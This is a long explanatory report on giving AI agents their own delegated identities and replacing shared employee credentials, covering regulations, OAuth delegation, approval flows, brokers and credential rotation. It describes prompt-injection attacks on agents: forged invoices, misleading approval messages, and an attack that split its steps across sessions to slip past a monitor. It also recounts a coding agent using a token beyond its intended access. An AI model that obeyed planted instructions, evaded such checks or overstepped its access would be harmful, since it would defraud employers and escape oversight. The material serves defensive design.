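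Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals, insurers and their contractors must assign each user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". If a nurse lets an agent update patient records under her login, the hospital has not clearly broken this rule, because the account still belongs only to her. But HIPAA also requires the hospital to record activity in systems that contain patient data and to verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be, and the hospital would struggle to show which changes the nurse made herself. If a second nurse uses the same agent under the first nurse's login, the violation is much clearer, because the records would show the second nurse's work under the first nurse's name. If the agent's maker receives patient data, the hospital also generally needs a specific contract with the maker, whichever account the agent uses.

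The US Food and Drug Administration has stricter rules, 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic signatures on electronic records it requires from companies such as drug makers. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and signatures based on passwords must "be used only by their genuine owners". If a laboratory analyst gives an agent her user ID and password and the agent signs a test record with them, her employer has very probably broken the rule. The employer could argue that the agent is only her tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Comet, but this is hard to accept for a signature, which is meant to show that a particular person wrote, reviewed or approved the record, because the analyst may never have seen a record that the agent signed by itself.

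An agent that only drafts records under the analyst's login raises a smaller problem. Part 11 requires an audit trail of what operators enter, change and delete, and the trail would attribute the agent's entries to her. The employer might still comply, but would have a harder time proving it. The analyst can avoid the signature problem by reviewing the draft and signing it herself.

Companies that handle payment card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard the card industry imposes by contract. Version 4.0.1 requires a unique ID for every user and allows shared accounts only as an exception, with a documented reason and management approval. Even then, every action must be attributable to an individual. If svc-finance could reach card numbers, sharing it between two colleagues and an agent would breach the standard, because nobody can tell which of them made a given change.

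An agent that uses one employee's login is a less obvious breach of PCI DSS, since no second person has the account. The company's main difficulty would be proving which actions were the employee's. The standard also requires a second login check, such as a code on a phone, for most access to systems that hold card data. It exempts accounts made for automated programs but not an employee's account. Either the employee completes the check for the agent, or the company stores the second factor where the agent can use it, which defeats the purpose of the check.

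The European Union's rules for financial firms come closest to prohibiting impersonation by agents. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out detailed requirements under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to most banks, insurers and investment firms. These firms must have policies ensuring that both the "natural persons and systems" that access their information are uniquely identified. Every staff member must have a unique identity with a matching account, and users must be identifiable for their actions at all times. If an agent logs in as an employee, the bank has identified the employee but not the system acting in her name. A bank could argue that the agent is part of the employee's own software, like her browser. Unless its regulator accepts that, the bank is in breach even if it can later work out which actions were the agent's.

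## What can replace a shared credential, and how much does it protect?

To distinguish Dana's approvals from her agent's in its records, an employer can give the agent its own identity and have Dana delegate part of her authority to it. Companies already use most of the necessary standards for ordinary software. The accounting system is the easiest place to start because the employer controls it.

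### Registering the agent

An administrator first adds invoice-agent to the company's identity system, which already holds the employees' accounts. The entry lists the agent's owner (Dana), its purpose (processing supplier invoices), the systems it may use and a date for checking whether anyone still needs it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies similarly advise organisations to treat every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges.

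Experts have not settled what else the entry should contain. In February 2026, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked the public which details are essential, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. The answers matter because if the employer runs twenty copies of the agent at the end of the month and the log lists them all as invoice-agent, it won't show which copy made a mistake.

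The agent also has to prove that it is invoice-agent. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, lets it do this without a password, which would be one more secret for someone to steal. A server checks properties of the agent's process, such as where it is running, and then issues it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, as ready for production use in identifying agents.

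### From Dana's consent to a token

Dana then logs in to the company's login server and sees that invoice-agent is requesting two scopes in the accounting system, one for entering invoices and one for approving them. She can grant both or only the first.

When the agent starts work, its software asks the login server for a token. Under OAuth Token Exchange, the 2020 standard by Jones and colleagues, the request includes one token that represents Dana and another that represents the agent. It can also name the system the agent will use and the scopes it needs. The login server checks both tokens. Dana's may list who is allowed to act for her, which lets the server refuse any other agent. If the checks pass, the server issues a new token. The table compares its main fields with those of an impersonation token for the same job.

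| Field | Meaning | Delegation token | Impersonation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (sub) | Whose authority the holder is using | dana | dana |
| Actor (act) | Who is using it | invoice-agent | (absent) |
| Audience (aud) | Which system should accept the token | accounting system | accounting system |
| Scope (scope) | What the holder may do | enter invoices, approve invoices | enter invoices, approve invoices |
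| Expiry (exp) | When the token stops working | 10:00 | 10:00 |

The two tokens differ only in the actor field. The impersonation token gives an agent the same access for the same length of time, but it identifies only Dana to the accounting system. It is still much safer than her password, because it expires at ten o'clock and doesn't let the agent change bank details.

An employer can't assume that a product supporting the standard will produce delegation tokens. If the agent's software sends only Dana's token, the resulting token can't be a delegation token. If it sends both Dana's token and the agent's, the standard still lets the login server decide whether to issue a token that names both. The accounting system also has to read the actor field, apply the agent's limits as well as Dana's, and write both names in its log. If it reads only the subject field, the log will still show only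 "dana".

Expiry limits the damage from a stolen or forgotten token. One token in the standard's examples lasts sixty seconds, and another lasts an hour. Short lifetimes matter because the exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If Dana leaves the company at 09:15 and an administrator cancels her original token, the agent's token may work until 10:00 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

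A token for several systems can also permit more than anyone intended. Suppose the agent needs to read Dana's mail and delete its own draft entries in the accounting system. If it requests one token with "read" and "delete" for both systems, it is asking for both rights in both systems, including the right to delete her mail. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

Dana's $10,000 limit is harder to express, because a scope is usually a short label such as "approve invoices". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a request specify details such as an amount or a supplier. If the accounting system doesn't support those details, the employer needs another program between the agent and the accounting system to reject invoices above the limit.

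### Asking Dana before a risky action

Some actions are useful but too risky to allow in advance. Suppose a supplier really has changed banks, and the agent has no permission to update the account number. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the agent's software ask the login server to get Dana's approval. The server sends a message to her phone and, if she approves, issues a token for the change.

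The request reaches Dana by a route the agent doesn't control. If the employer instead wrote "always ask before changing bank details" in the agent's instructions, a forged invoice might lead the agent to ignore it. Muruaga argues that such a rule is not equivalent to one that a separate program enforces.

The separate route helps only if the change Dana approves is the one the agent makes. In CIBA, the requesting program can supply the short message that appears on her phone, so a manipulated agent might describe a harmless change and then make a different one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a research system called SUDP that prevents this. SUDP ties the approval to a standard description of the operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches that description.

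A problem that is harder to fix is that people approve requests without reading them. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that approval through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents.

The number of requests depends on which actions the employer wants the agent to ask about. If the agent asks Dana about each of her thirty daily invoices, she will probably stop reading the messages within a week. If it asks only about new bank details, she may see a few messages a year and have reason to call the supplier. NIST also mentions work on "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned series of actions at once. Dana would see fewer prompts, but the agent would have to ask again before taking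 any step outside the plan.

### Systems that accept only a password

The supplier's portal has no scopes or agent accounts, so logging in still requires Dana's password. A credential broker can use the password without revealing it to the agent. The employer stores the password in the broker, and the agent sends the broker a request such as "download this month's invoices". The broker then logs in, fetches the files and returns them to the agent.

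Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a strict version of this design in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. The agent receives only a handle, a reference that works through the broker and the agent can't export. If a service can't keep the real credential away from the agent, a remote gateway must check permission before the agent can use the service. The agent can't use services that allow neither arrangement.

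How much a broker protects depends on which requests it accepts. If the broker can only download invoices, a planted instruction can't make the agent change Dana's contact details on the portal. If it fills in the login page and hands the open browser session to the agent, the password is safe, but the agent can do anything Dana's account allows. The broker can also record which requests came from the agent, although the portal will still log them all under Dana's name. This is still impersonation on the portal, and the supplier can forbid it in its terms.

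A broker would have helped at PocketOS if it had held the only copy of the token for managing web addresses. The coding agent would have searched the files and found nothing to use. But a broker gathers many secrets in one place, so an attacker who breaks into it may get all of them.

Agents can also acquire new credentials while they work, and Zhu and Wang mainly address this problem. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on a small cloud computer that can only read data. It pays the right amount to the right company, so every check on the payment passes, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Their broker therefore quarantines anything the agent obtains until the broker has determined what the new resource can do.

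In one test of 18 cases, the broker allowed both harmless requests and stopped all 16 unsafe ones before they could start an unauthorised program. The researchers had defined all the cases in advance, so the test is good evidence that the software follows its own rules. It provides little evidence of how well the design would resist an attacker who looks for cases they hadn't considered.

### Making stolen tokens less useful

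Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a system accepts from anyone who presents them. A thief who copies the agent's token can enter and approve invoices from his own computer until the token expires.

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, ties the token to a pair of cryptographic keys that the agent's software creates. The login server links the token to the public key, and the software keeps the private key and signs each request with it. A thief who finds only the token, for example in a log file, can't produce the signature. NIST writes that DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft.

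DPoP doesn't help when the thief can also copy the private key or run code on the agent's computer. It would have made the tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift in 2025 harder to use, but only if the keys had been out of the thieves' reach. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an agent that has obeyed a forged invoice still signs its requests correctly.

### Identifying agents on the open web

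A shopping agent may visit websites that have no agreement with its maker. Companies and standards groups are working on signed identification for such cases. The agent's maker publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with the matching private key. The website can then verify which company's agent is visiting. According to South's paper, robust identification of web agents is necessary to keep websites from closing themselves off.

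If Dana's agent signed its requests, the supplier's portal could let it download invoices under her login but block it from changing anything. The portal would still need the login to determine whose agent it is, because the signature identifies only the agent's maker.

A signature can stop one agent from posing as another, but an agent can still visit a website without one, so websites can't conclude that an unsigned visitor is human. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon suggests that makers will avoid identifying their agents as long as websites use identification mainly to turn agents away.

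### Where the standards stand

An employer can use delegation tokens within its own systems today. The standards are less complete for agents that work through MCP or across companies.

A March 2025 revision of MCP added OAuth-based rules for remote logins, which it recommended but did not require. South's October 2025 paper reports that the protocol's developers settled on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version that protects against attackers who intercept a login before it is complete. MCP also recommends that tool servers leave login decisions to a dedicated login server, so a company can manage agents with the system it uses for its employees. But South criticises the automatic registration that many MCP servers offer. If anyone can register a program without proving who they are, the server ends up with many anonymous clients.

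South also found that MCP did not fully standardise how a tool server logs in to the service behind it. This gap could undo much of the employer's work, because Dana's agent might present a correct delegation token to an MCP server that then uses svc-finance to reach the accounting system. The log would show only svc-finance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) still describes the permission scopes in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, as coarse.

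The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is considering several additions:

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Actor Profile | A consistent way to name the agent in different kinds of token | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November unless renewed |
| AIMS | An overall design for agent identity, built from existing standards | Individual draft, with unfinished security sections in April 2026 |
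| Transaction Tokens | A way to pass authorization details along a chain of people and agents | In development, according to NIST |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for one application to get access to another through the company's login system | Emerging, according to NIST |

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that the 2020 standard provides the actor field, but no specification defines how to use it consistently across the kinds of token that companies exchange. Two products can therefore both support delegation and still fail to interpret each other's tokens.

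NIST hasn't yet produced a practical guide. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the agency's February concept paper proposed building a demonstration from commercially available products and publishing the lessons. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October Booth (2026) published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In mid-November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which listed a draft project description as future work. SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of AI. An employer that waits for the finished guide will probably wait until well into 2027.

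### What limits on permissions achieve

A delegation token protects against a forged invoice only through the limits it sets on the agent. Someone has to choose those limits for each task, and several research systems try to do this automatically. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, which selects the permissions that an agent's proposed plan requires, and a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens with scopes matched to a description of the task. These methods spare Dana a long list of choices, but the survey notes that choosing scopes may depend on a model, which can choose badly. Also, if the agent reads a forged invoice before planning, the plan may already include the forger's request.

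Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* measures what good limits can achieve. A program outside the model checks every action the agent proposes. It rejects actions that exceed the agent's permissions or don't fit the task the user declared at the start. It also rejects forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email.

The most demanding test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. Muruaga had the test software insert the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a model that had already obeyed a planted instruction. Two other tests used collections of prepared attacks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and checked whether the program would block each one.

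| Test | Attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Deleting data or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Altering records, bookings or calendars | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
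| Agent Security Bench | All attacks (400) | 100% | 15.0% |

The success rates without limits are high by design, because these tests assume that the model does what the attacker wants. They don't measure how often a forger would succeed in making it do so.

Limits worked best against data theft. Stealing data usually takes two steps, so the program can allow either step alone but forbid the combination. They did much less against harmful actions that take only one permitted step. In the AgentDojo test, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of those 18 the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. Twelve of the 14 created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment.

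Dana's agent has the same weakness. Its task is to approve invoices, so the program would need to check details to catch a forged one, such as whether the company ordered anything from this supplier. Muruaga leaves such checks to other systems.

The results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In the settings tested, three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight rules about longer sequences were enough. A company with hundreds of applications would have to find its own dangerous combinations without a benchmark to show which it had missed.

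Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed both the defence and the rules for each setting, so an ordinary company's first attempt would probably do worse. In a further test, the program blocked 23 of 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. The remaining attack split its steps between two sessions. The program doesn't keep the agent's history after a session ends, so an agent could read a confidential file in one session and send it out in the next.

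### The cost in unfinished tasks

These limits also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged across the four settings, the agent finished about 84% of the users' tasks without limits and 70% with strict limits. When a simulated person approved the actions that needed only approval, the agent finished about 76%. Even with that help, the limits kept the agent from finishing about one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have finished.

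The loss in performance varied widely. With simulated approval, performance did not drop on travel tasks but fell by 13 percentage points on Slack tasks. A company could therefore start with agents whose work follows a regular pattern and learn which limits interfere with that work. The simulated person never got tired or approved the wrong thing, so the test doesn't measure how well Dana would use the same power to approve.

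Muruaga also compared the program with Progent, an earlier system that checks each action and its details against written rules. With the same model and tasks, no attack succeeded against either system. Progent's agents finished more tasks by an average of 1.6 percentage points, a difference Muruaga had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The model was free to ignore planted instructions in this comparison, so some attacks may have failed for that reason rather than because either system blocked them. Still, the result suggests that a company can get much of the benefit from simple rules about individual actions, at least against the attacks in this benchmark.

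### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose Dana's agent receives a long contract with an invoice and asks a second agent to find the payment terms. The second agent may need to check them in the accounting system. Under the 2020 standard, the second agent's token can list Dana as the subject, the second agent as the current actor and invoice-agent as the earlier actor, so an auditor can follow the whole chain of delegation.

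The record alone doesn't reduce anyone's authority. If the login server copies the original scopes into the new token, the second agent can approve invoices even though it only needs to look up payment terms. The accounting system can't use the chain to stop it, because under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and excluded from access decisions. The software has to request narrower scopes at each step, and the login server has to refuse broader ones.

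Muruaga's design calculates the reduction automatically. Each agent gets only the permissions that appear both in the previous agent's list and in the list for its own role:

permissions of the new agent = permissions of the previous agent ∩ permissions of the new agent's role

Suppose invoice-agent may read, enter and approve invoices, and it passes work to a second agent whose role allows it to read and search. The second agent may then only read, because that is the only action both are allowed. Each agent also inherits every forbidden combination from the previous one and adds those of its own role, so no agent can drop a prohibition by passing on the work.

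Muruaga proves that under these rules the damage an agent can do never grows from one step to the next. The proof also requires each new agent to inherit the record of what earlier agents have used. If invoice-agent has a daily limit of $50,000 and has already approved $40,000, a second agent with permission to approve invoices must start with $10,000 left. Otherwise, an attacker could get a new $50,000 limit by making the first agent hand over its work.

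*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes tokens that carry their own permissions, which any holder can restrict further but none can expand. These tokens would suit agents from different companies, which may not share a login server, but only if every system that handles the tokens can check them.

### Would agent accounts become a new problem?

If every agent gets its own account, a large company could soon have thousands of them, and companies already struggle to manage their software accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. That figure covers all kinds of software, not only AI agents. A forgotten account may keep its permissions for years, and an attacker who finds it can use it unnoticed.

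Shared access has the advantage of ending when the employee leaves. If Dana leaves the company, the personnel department tells the administrators to close her account, and an agent that depends on her login stops working. But nobody gets a reminder to close a separate agent account such as invoice-agent. An employer that creates agent accounts without a plan for removing them could therefore end up with more forgotten access than before.

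Sharing a credential doesn't reduce the number of agents with access. If fifty agents use svc-finance, the list of accounts is shorter, but the company still has fifty agents to manage and can't see them on the list. The svc-finance key will also stay active after all fifty are retired, because the bank import needs it. With separate accounts, an administrator can at least find an agent that has been inactive for three months and switch it off.

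A company also doesn't need a permanent account for every copy of an agent. It can register invoice-agent once and use SPIFFE to give each running copy a short-lived certificate. The number of permanent entries then grows with the number of jobs agents do, which is much smaller than the number of copies. South recommends managing agents through the systems that already create and close employees' accounts. Such a system could suspend invoice-agent the day Dana leaves, until someone else agrees to own it.

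Agents that serve several people need a more careful rule. If Dana and a colleague have both authorised the same agent, Dana's departure should end its access to her suppliers but not to her colleague's. VERA, another system in the November survey, records who authorised whom and lets a shared agent continue as long as one independent authorisation remains valid.

The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid permanent accounts with permanent keys and accounts that nobody owns. It does little to justify leaving agents on employees' logins, because the company would still have the same number of agents to manage and would know less about them.

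## What has to be done to undo credential sharing, and what drives the cost?

Giving invoice-agent its own account doesn't by itself stop the agent from using Dana's. The agent's settings may still contain her password, her browser session may still be open, and several people still know a key for svc-finance. Her employer has to give each agent a new way to get access, then withdraw the old credential without disrupting the people and programs that legitimately depend on it.

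### Finding the agents

The employer first lists its agents, the systems they use and the credential each agent uses for each system. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, head of the identity company Orchid, recommends recording five things for each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, the authority these give it in practice, and what it does when it runs. His example is an agent that sets up new employees and connects to the personnel, payroll and ticketing systems. Any of those connections may use an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or a "borrowed human account".

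Borrowed accounts are the hardest to find. Many systems let an administrator export a list of API keys or OAuth grants, but no list shows that an agent has Dana's password. The employer has to look for indirect signs, such as approvals at three in the morning, forty entries in a minute or a login from a data centre. A browser agent on Dana's own laptop may show none of these. In that case it is best to ask her, and she is more likely to answer honestly if the employer offers to replace the agent's access and doesn't threaten to punish her.

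Copies of credentials also turn up in places people have forgotten. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, analysed data that malicious software had collected from 6,943 developers' computers and build servers. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it reports that each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The company also found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of which worked at the time. It partly blames official setup guides that tell users to put keys in those files.

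An automated search can also make the job look bigger than it is. When GitHub searched more than 15,000 of its own code repositories, it found over 20,000 apparent secrets. About 18,000 of these were in five repositories. Those 18,000 secrets were all inactive, many of them made up for testing, and GitHub closed these cases within days. The other 2,000 or so needed individual decisions, and the whole clean-up took nine months.

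If the employer skips this step, it will discover some of its agents only when they stop working. It may never discover others, because they keep running in sessions that nobody knew to end.

### Tracing what depends on each credential

Before changing the svc-finance key, an administrator needs to know about the nightly import, the two colleagues who fix it and every agent that uses the account. *Remediate leaked secrets*, a guide from the credential-storage vendor HashiCorp, suggests checking the configuration database where teams record what their applications require. Uses that nobody recorded there still appear in the logs, but the logs attribute everything to svc-finance. The administrator can recognise the import because it runs at the same time every night. If a colleague and an agent connect through the same server during the day, the administrator may not be able to tell them apart.

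This can take a long time for a single credential. GitGuardian describes a customer that spent 18 hours of a weekend working out which systems one leaked key affected. This is a vendor's anecdote about an emergency, so it is a poor guide to the average, but it shows how long the worst cases can take.

The administrator should also test what a credential permits, because its owner may be wrong about it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for exposed keys and wrote to the owners. One developer, whose firmware runs in the radio transmitters of drones and toys, replied that his GitHub token could only read public code, but when he checked, he found that it had full access. The founder of PocketOS was also wrong about what his domain token permitted.

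An administrator who changes the key before tracing its uses will probably break the import. If nobody notices the failure until the end of the month, the accounts will be missing several weeks of bank statements.

### Owners and permissions

Somebody then has to take responsibility for each agent. GitHub could often tell that a credential worked but not who could replace it, because some repositories had no clear owner. This led to a separate project to assign lasting owners to all repositories and stored secrets. Shilpi Mittal, a security engineer interviewed by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, describes an audit at a multinational conglomerate that found permanent credentials "with no obvious ownership".

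When an agent runs on Dana's login, she looks like the owner even if she isn't. A colleague in another department may have built the agent, and a third person may rely on its reports. If the employer asks only Dana, she may agree to switch off an agent she has never heard of. If the employer names no owner, nobody can say whether it matters if the agent breaks, and administrators tend to leave the old access in place to be safe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for companies to record an owner and a business purpose before they issue a credential.

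The owner must next decide what access the task needs. For ordinary software, an administrator can look at what an account did over the past few months and permit only that. Dana's log mixes her actions with the agent's, so this method would give the agent permission to change bank details, which only Dana ever did. The owner has to work from a description of the task instead, and remember jobs that come up only at the end of a quarter or a year.

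If the employer skips this decision and copies all of Dana's permissions to invoice-agent, a forged invoice can do as much damage as before. The employer may intend to reduce the permissions later, but such work tends to get delayed. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that outside suppliers took nearly eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails and a frustrated employee may give it the password again.

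### Building the new route and running both

The employer can now register the agent, set up its tokens and change its software to use them. The accounting system may need changes too. An approver called invoice-agent will break any approval rule that relies on every approver being an employee with a manager, and any monthly report that counts approvals by staff member. These problems didn't arise while the agent used Dana's credentials.

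The ride-hailing company Uber has published an account of how it changed its identity systems for AI agents in 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that Uber first considered a separate proxy to handle calls between agents, but found that keeping a complete record of who was acting for whom required changes to the applications themselves. It therefore built standard software that exchanges tokens and passes on the record, so that each team didn't have to write its own. Thousands of internal agents now use it. Uber already used SPIRE, an implementation of the SPIFFE standard, to identify its programs across several clouds. A company without such a system would have to build or buy one before it could copy Uber's other changes.

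For a while, the shared credential and the agent's own token both need to work. The agent might first use its own token only to read invoices, then to enter them, and finally to approve them. The employer has to make sure that the agent uses only one of the two to approve each invoice, or it may pay twice.

Such a test can give a false pass. If the agent's software is set to try Dana's login whenever its own token fails, every invoice goes through, and entries made with her login look like her own work. The employer can prevent this by removing her password from the agent's settings before the final test, while leaving it valid for Dana. Any missing permission will then show up as an error.

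The old and new routes should overlap for a while, because otherwise each of those errors interrupts the business. The overlap also has to end, or the employer will have paid for a new route and still have all the risks of the old one.

Switching is safest one agent at a time, on a quiet day, with a way to reverse the change. Afterwards, the agent's new entries should appear under invoice-agent, and the number under Dana's name should fall. If her account used to record 340 changes a week and the agent made 40 of them, it should now record about 300. This check is rough because Dana's own work varies from week to week.

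### Withdrawing the old credential

The old password or key still works at this point, so it has to be replaced, which is called rotation. Rotating too early can stop a business completely. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, describes how engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to replace the credentials that its R2 storage service used. They left a setting out of a command, which installed the new credentials in a development copy of the service. Believing that the live service had them, the engineers deleted the old ones 18 minutes later. The deletion took about an hour to spread through the system, and for the next 67 minutes every attempt to store data failed, along with about 35% of attempts to read it.

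Cloudflare's engineers now have to confirm in the logs that the live service is using the new credential before they delete the old one. They can do this because each credential has its own identifier. Dana's password has no such identifier, and she uses it every day, so her account never has a period of inactivity that would prove the agents have stopped using it.

The employer can give Dana a new password and watch for failed logins with the old one. A failure from an unfamiliar address probably comes from a program that nobody found earlier. But a program that keeps retrying may lock Dana's account, and other programs may fail unnoticed. *Agent identity*, an announcement from the workplace AI vendor Glean, notes that scheduled agents using a person's token can silently stop working after a password reset or a change of role. The first sign may be a report that doesn't arrive. The employer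 should therefore change the password when people are available to notice problems, not on the evening before a payment run.

The import and both colleagues first need their own replacements for the svc-finance key. An administrator may then be able to disable the key for a month without deleting it, and turn it back on if the month-end accounts fail. Auth0, a login company, cites this dependence on shared accounts as a reason to give agents separate identities.

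Changing the password may not end all access to the account. Open browser sessions, OAuth grants and API keys created through the account may keep working, so the administrator has to revoke each one separately. The new password also has to be kept from the agent. If someone saves it in the browser profile that the agent uses, the sharing resumes.

Keeping old and new credentials valid at the same time is sensible in a planned move but dangerous after a theft. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the company changed its credentials on 1 March 2026 after a break-in but missed some, which let the attacker return on 19 March and publish malicious versions of its security scanner Trivy. A security advisory carried by GCVE, a vulnerability database, adds that the company didn't revoke all the old credentials at once. For a few days, the attacker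 could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. An employer that suspects a theft should revoke all its credentials at once and accept the interruption.

Finally, the administrator monitors attempts to use the old credential for long enough that monthly and quarterly jobs will have run. The administrator can then mark the old account as retired. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping retired identities on record because an investigator may later need to know what they did. GitHub generally refused to delete unused repositories for the same reason.

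### How often people finish the job

The best-known evidence on rotation comes from GitGuardian, which searches public code on GitHub for credentials published by accident. It retested the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Only about one in twelve of those that worked in the first retest had stopped working a year later, which suggests that owners who don't act early rarely act at all. GitGuardian's summary page *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) gives similar figures for credentials from later years: 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 still worked.

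These are leaked credentials, and few of the 2022 ones can have belonged to today's AI agents. Many of the owners are probably individuals with abandoned projects who never noticed the leak. The 64% should therefore not be read as a forecast of how often a company with a budget and a plan would fail, and GitHub, which had both, closed every case in nine months. However, a leak gives an owner who notices it an urgent reason to change a key, so owners might act even less often on a password that an agent merely shares.

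GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of breaking something. It says rotation is "almost never a single button click", since people copy credentials into build systems, software packages and the settings of other teams and suppliers. The company sells a remedy for this, but independent research is consistent with its explanation. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys for 14 services and tracked them after notifying the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked, or 56% of the 1,175.

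Many owners had thus hidden the key without disabling it, and anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Owners of the most popular websites were less likely to disable keys than owners of moderately popular ones. Demir and colleagues suggest that large sites may use the same key in more places, which makes it harder to replace. They also suggest that, across sites of all sizes, some owners may have left keys active because they believed removing them was enough or because the keys could only read public data. The results also differed widely by service, with owners disabling 55% of the keys for Amazon's cloud but only one key each for Telegram and Bitly.

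Verizon's 2025 study appears to show much faster fixes than GitGuardian's data. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian reproduces the underlying chart, which covers 141 cases. The chart shows the days until each fix, so it presumably leaves out credentials that nobody fixed, which make up most of GitGuardian's sample. If so, the two findings are compatible.

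Interviews with developers suggest that even attentive owners can struggle to fix a leaked secret. In *Pushed by Accident* (2022), ten participants said they had revoked or changed the secrets they leaked, but three had done neither. Some participants thought learning and combining several ways to fix a leak was too complex and time-consuming.

### A simple cost model

An employer can estimate the cost of the whole move by adding four items:

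total cost = discovery + work on each connection + licences and infrastructure + disruption

A connection here means one agent's access to one system, so Dana's agent has three: her mail, the accounting system and the supplier's portal. The work on each connection runs from tracing the old credential to withdrawing it.

Consider an illustrative company with 140 connections. Suppose 110 of them lead to systems that support delegation and take 6 hours each. The other 30 lead to systems that don't, and take 30 hours each because somebody has to build and test a credential broker that accepts only certain requests. The work comes to

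110 × 6 + 30 × 30 = 660 + 900 = 1,560 hours,

or 39 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. The difficult connections are about a fifth of the total (21%) but take 58% of the time.

All of these numbers are invented, but survey data suggests they are not absurd. Dana's agent, with two easy connections and one difficult one, would take 42 hours, or a little over five working days. Among the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents, 43% said that setting up access for a typical agent takes one to ten days. That range doesn't include the tracing and withdrawal also needed for an agent that already shares a login.

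The total changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Hours | Share spent on difficult connections |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,560 | 58% |
| The company finds a tenth more connections of each kind | 1,716 | 58% |
| Ten of the 110 easy connections turn out to be difficult | 1,800 | 67% |
| Easy connections take 12 hours | 2,220 | 41% |
| Difficult connections take 60 hours | 2,460 | 73% |

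Wrongly classifying a connection as easy adds 24 hours, four times as much as overlooking an easy one. It is therefore worth checking early whether each system supports delegation, and whether it records both the person's and the agent's names as well as accepting the token.

The model can also overstate the cost, because several agents often use the same system. Suppose the 30 difficult connections lead to only six systems, and each system needs 25 hours of work once and 5 hours for every agent that connects to it. Those connections then take 6 × 25 + 30 × 5 = 300 hours instead of 900, and the total falls to 960. Uber's standard software saves work in the same way. A company whose agents each use different suppliers' portals benefits little.

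Licence and infrastructure costs depend less on the number of connections. Mittal says that at the conglomerate, each new business unit or environment needed its own copy of the old credential store, with its own servers and maintenance. The company tested several replacements side by side and tried them with pilot teams before choosing one. During such a change, a company may have to pay for both the old and new products, and it doesn't always stop using the old one afterwards. GitGuardian says it has seen companies pay for five such products when they needed two.

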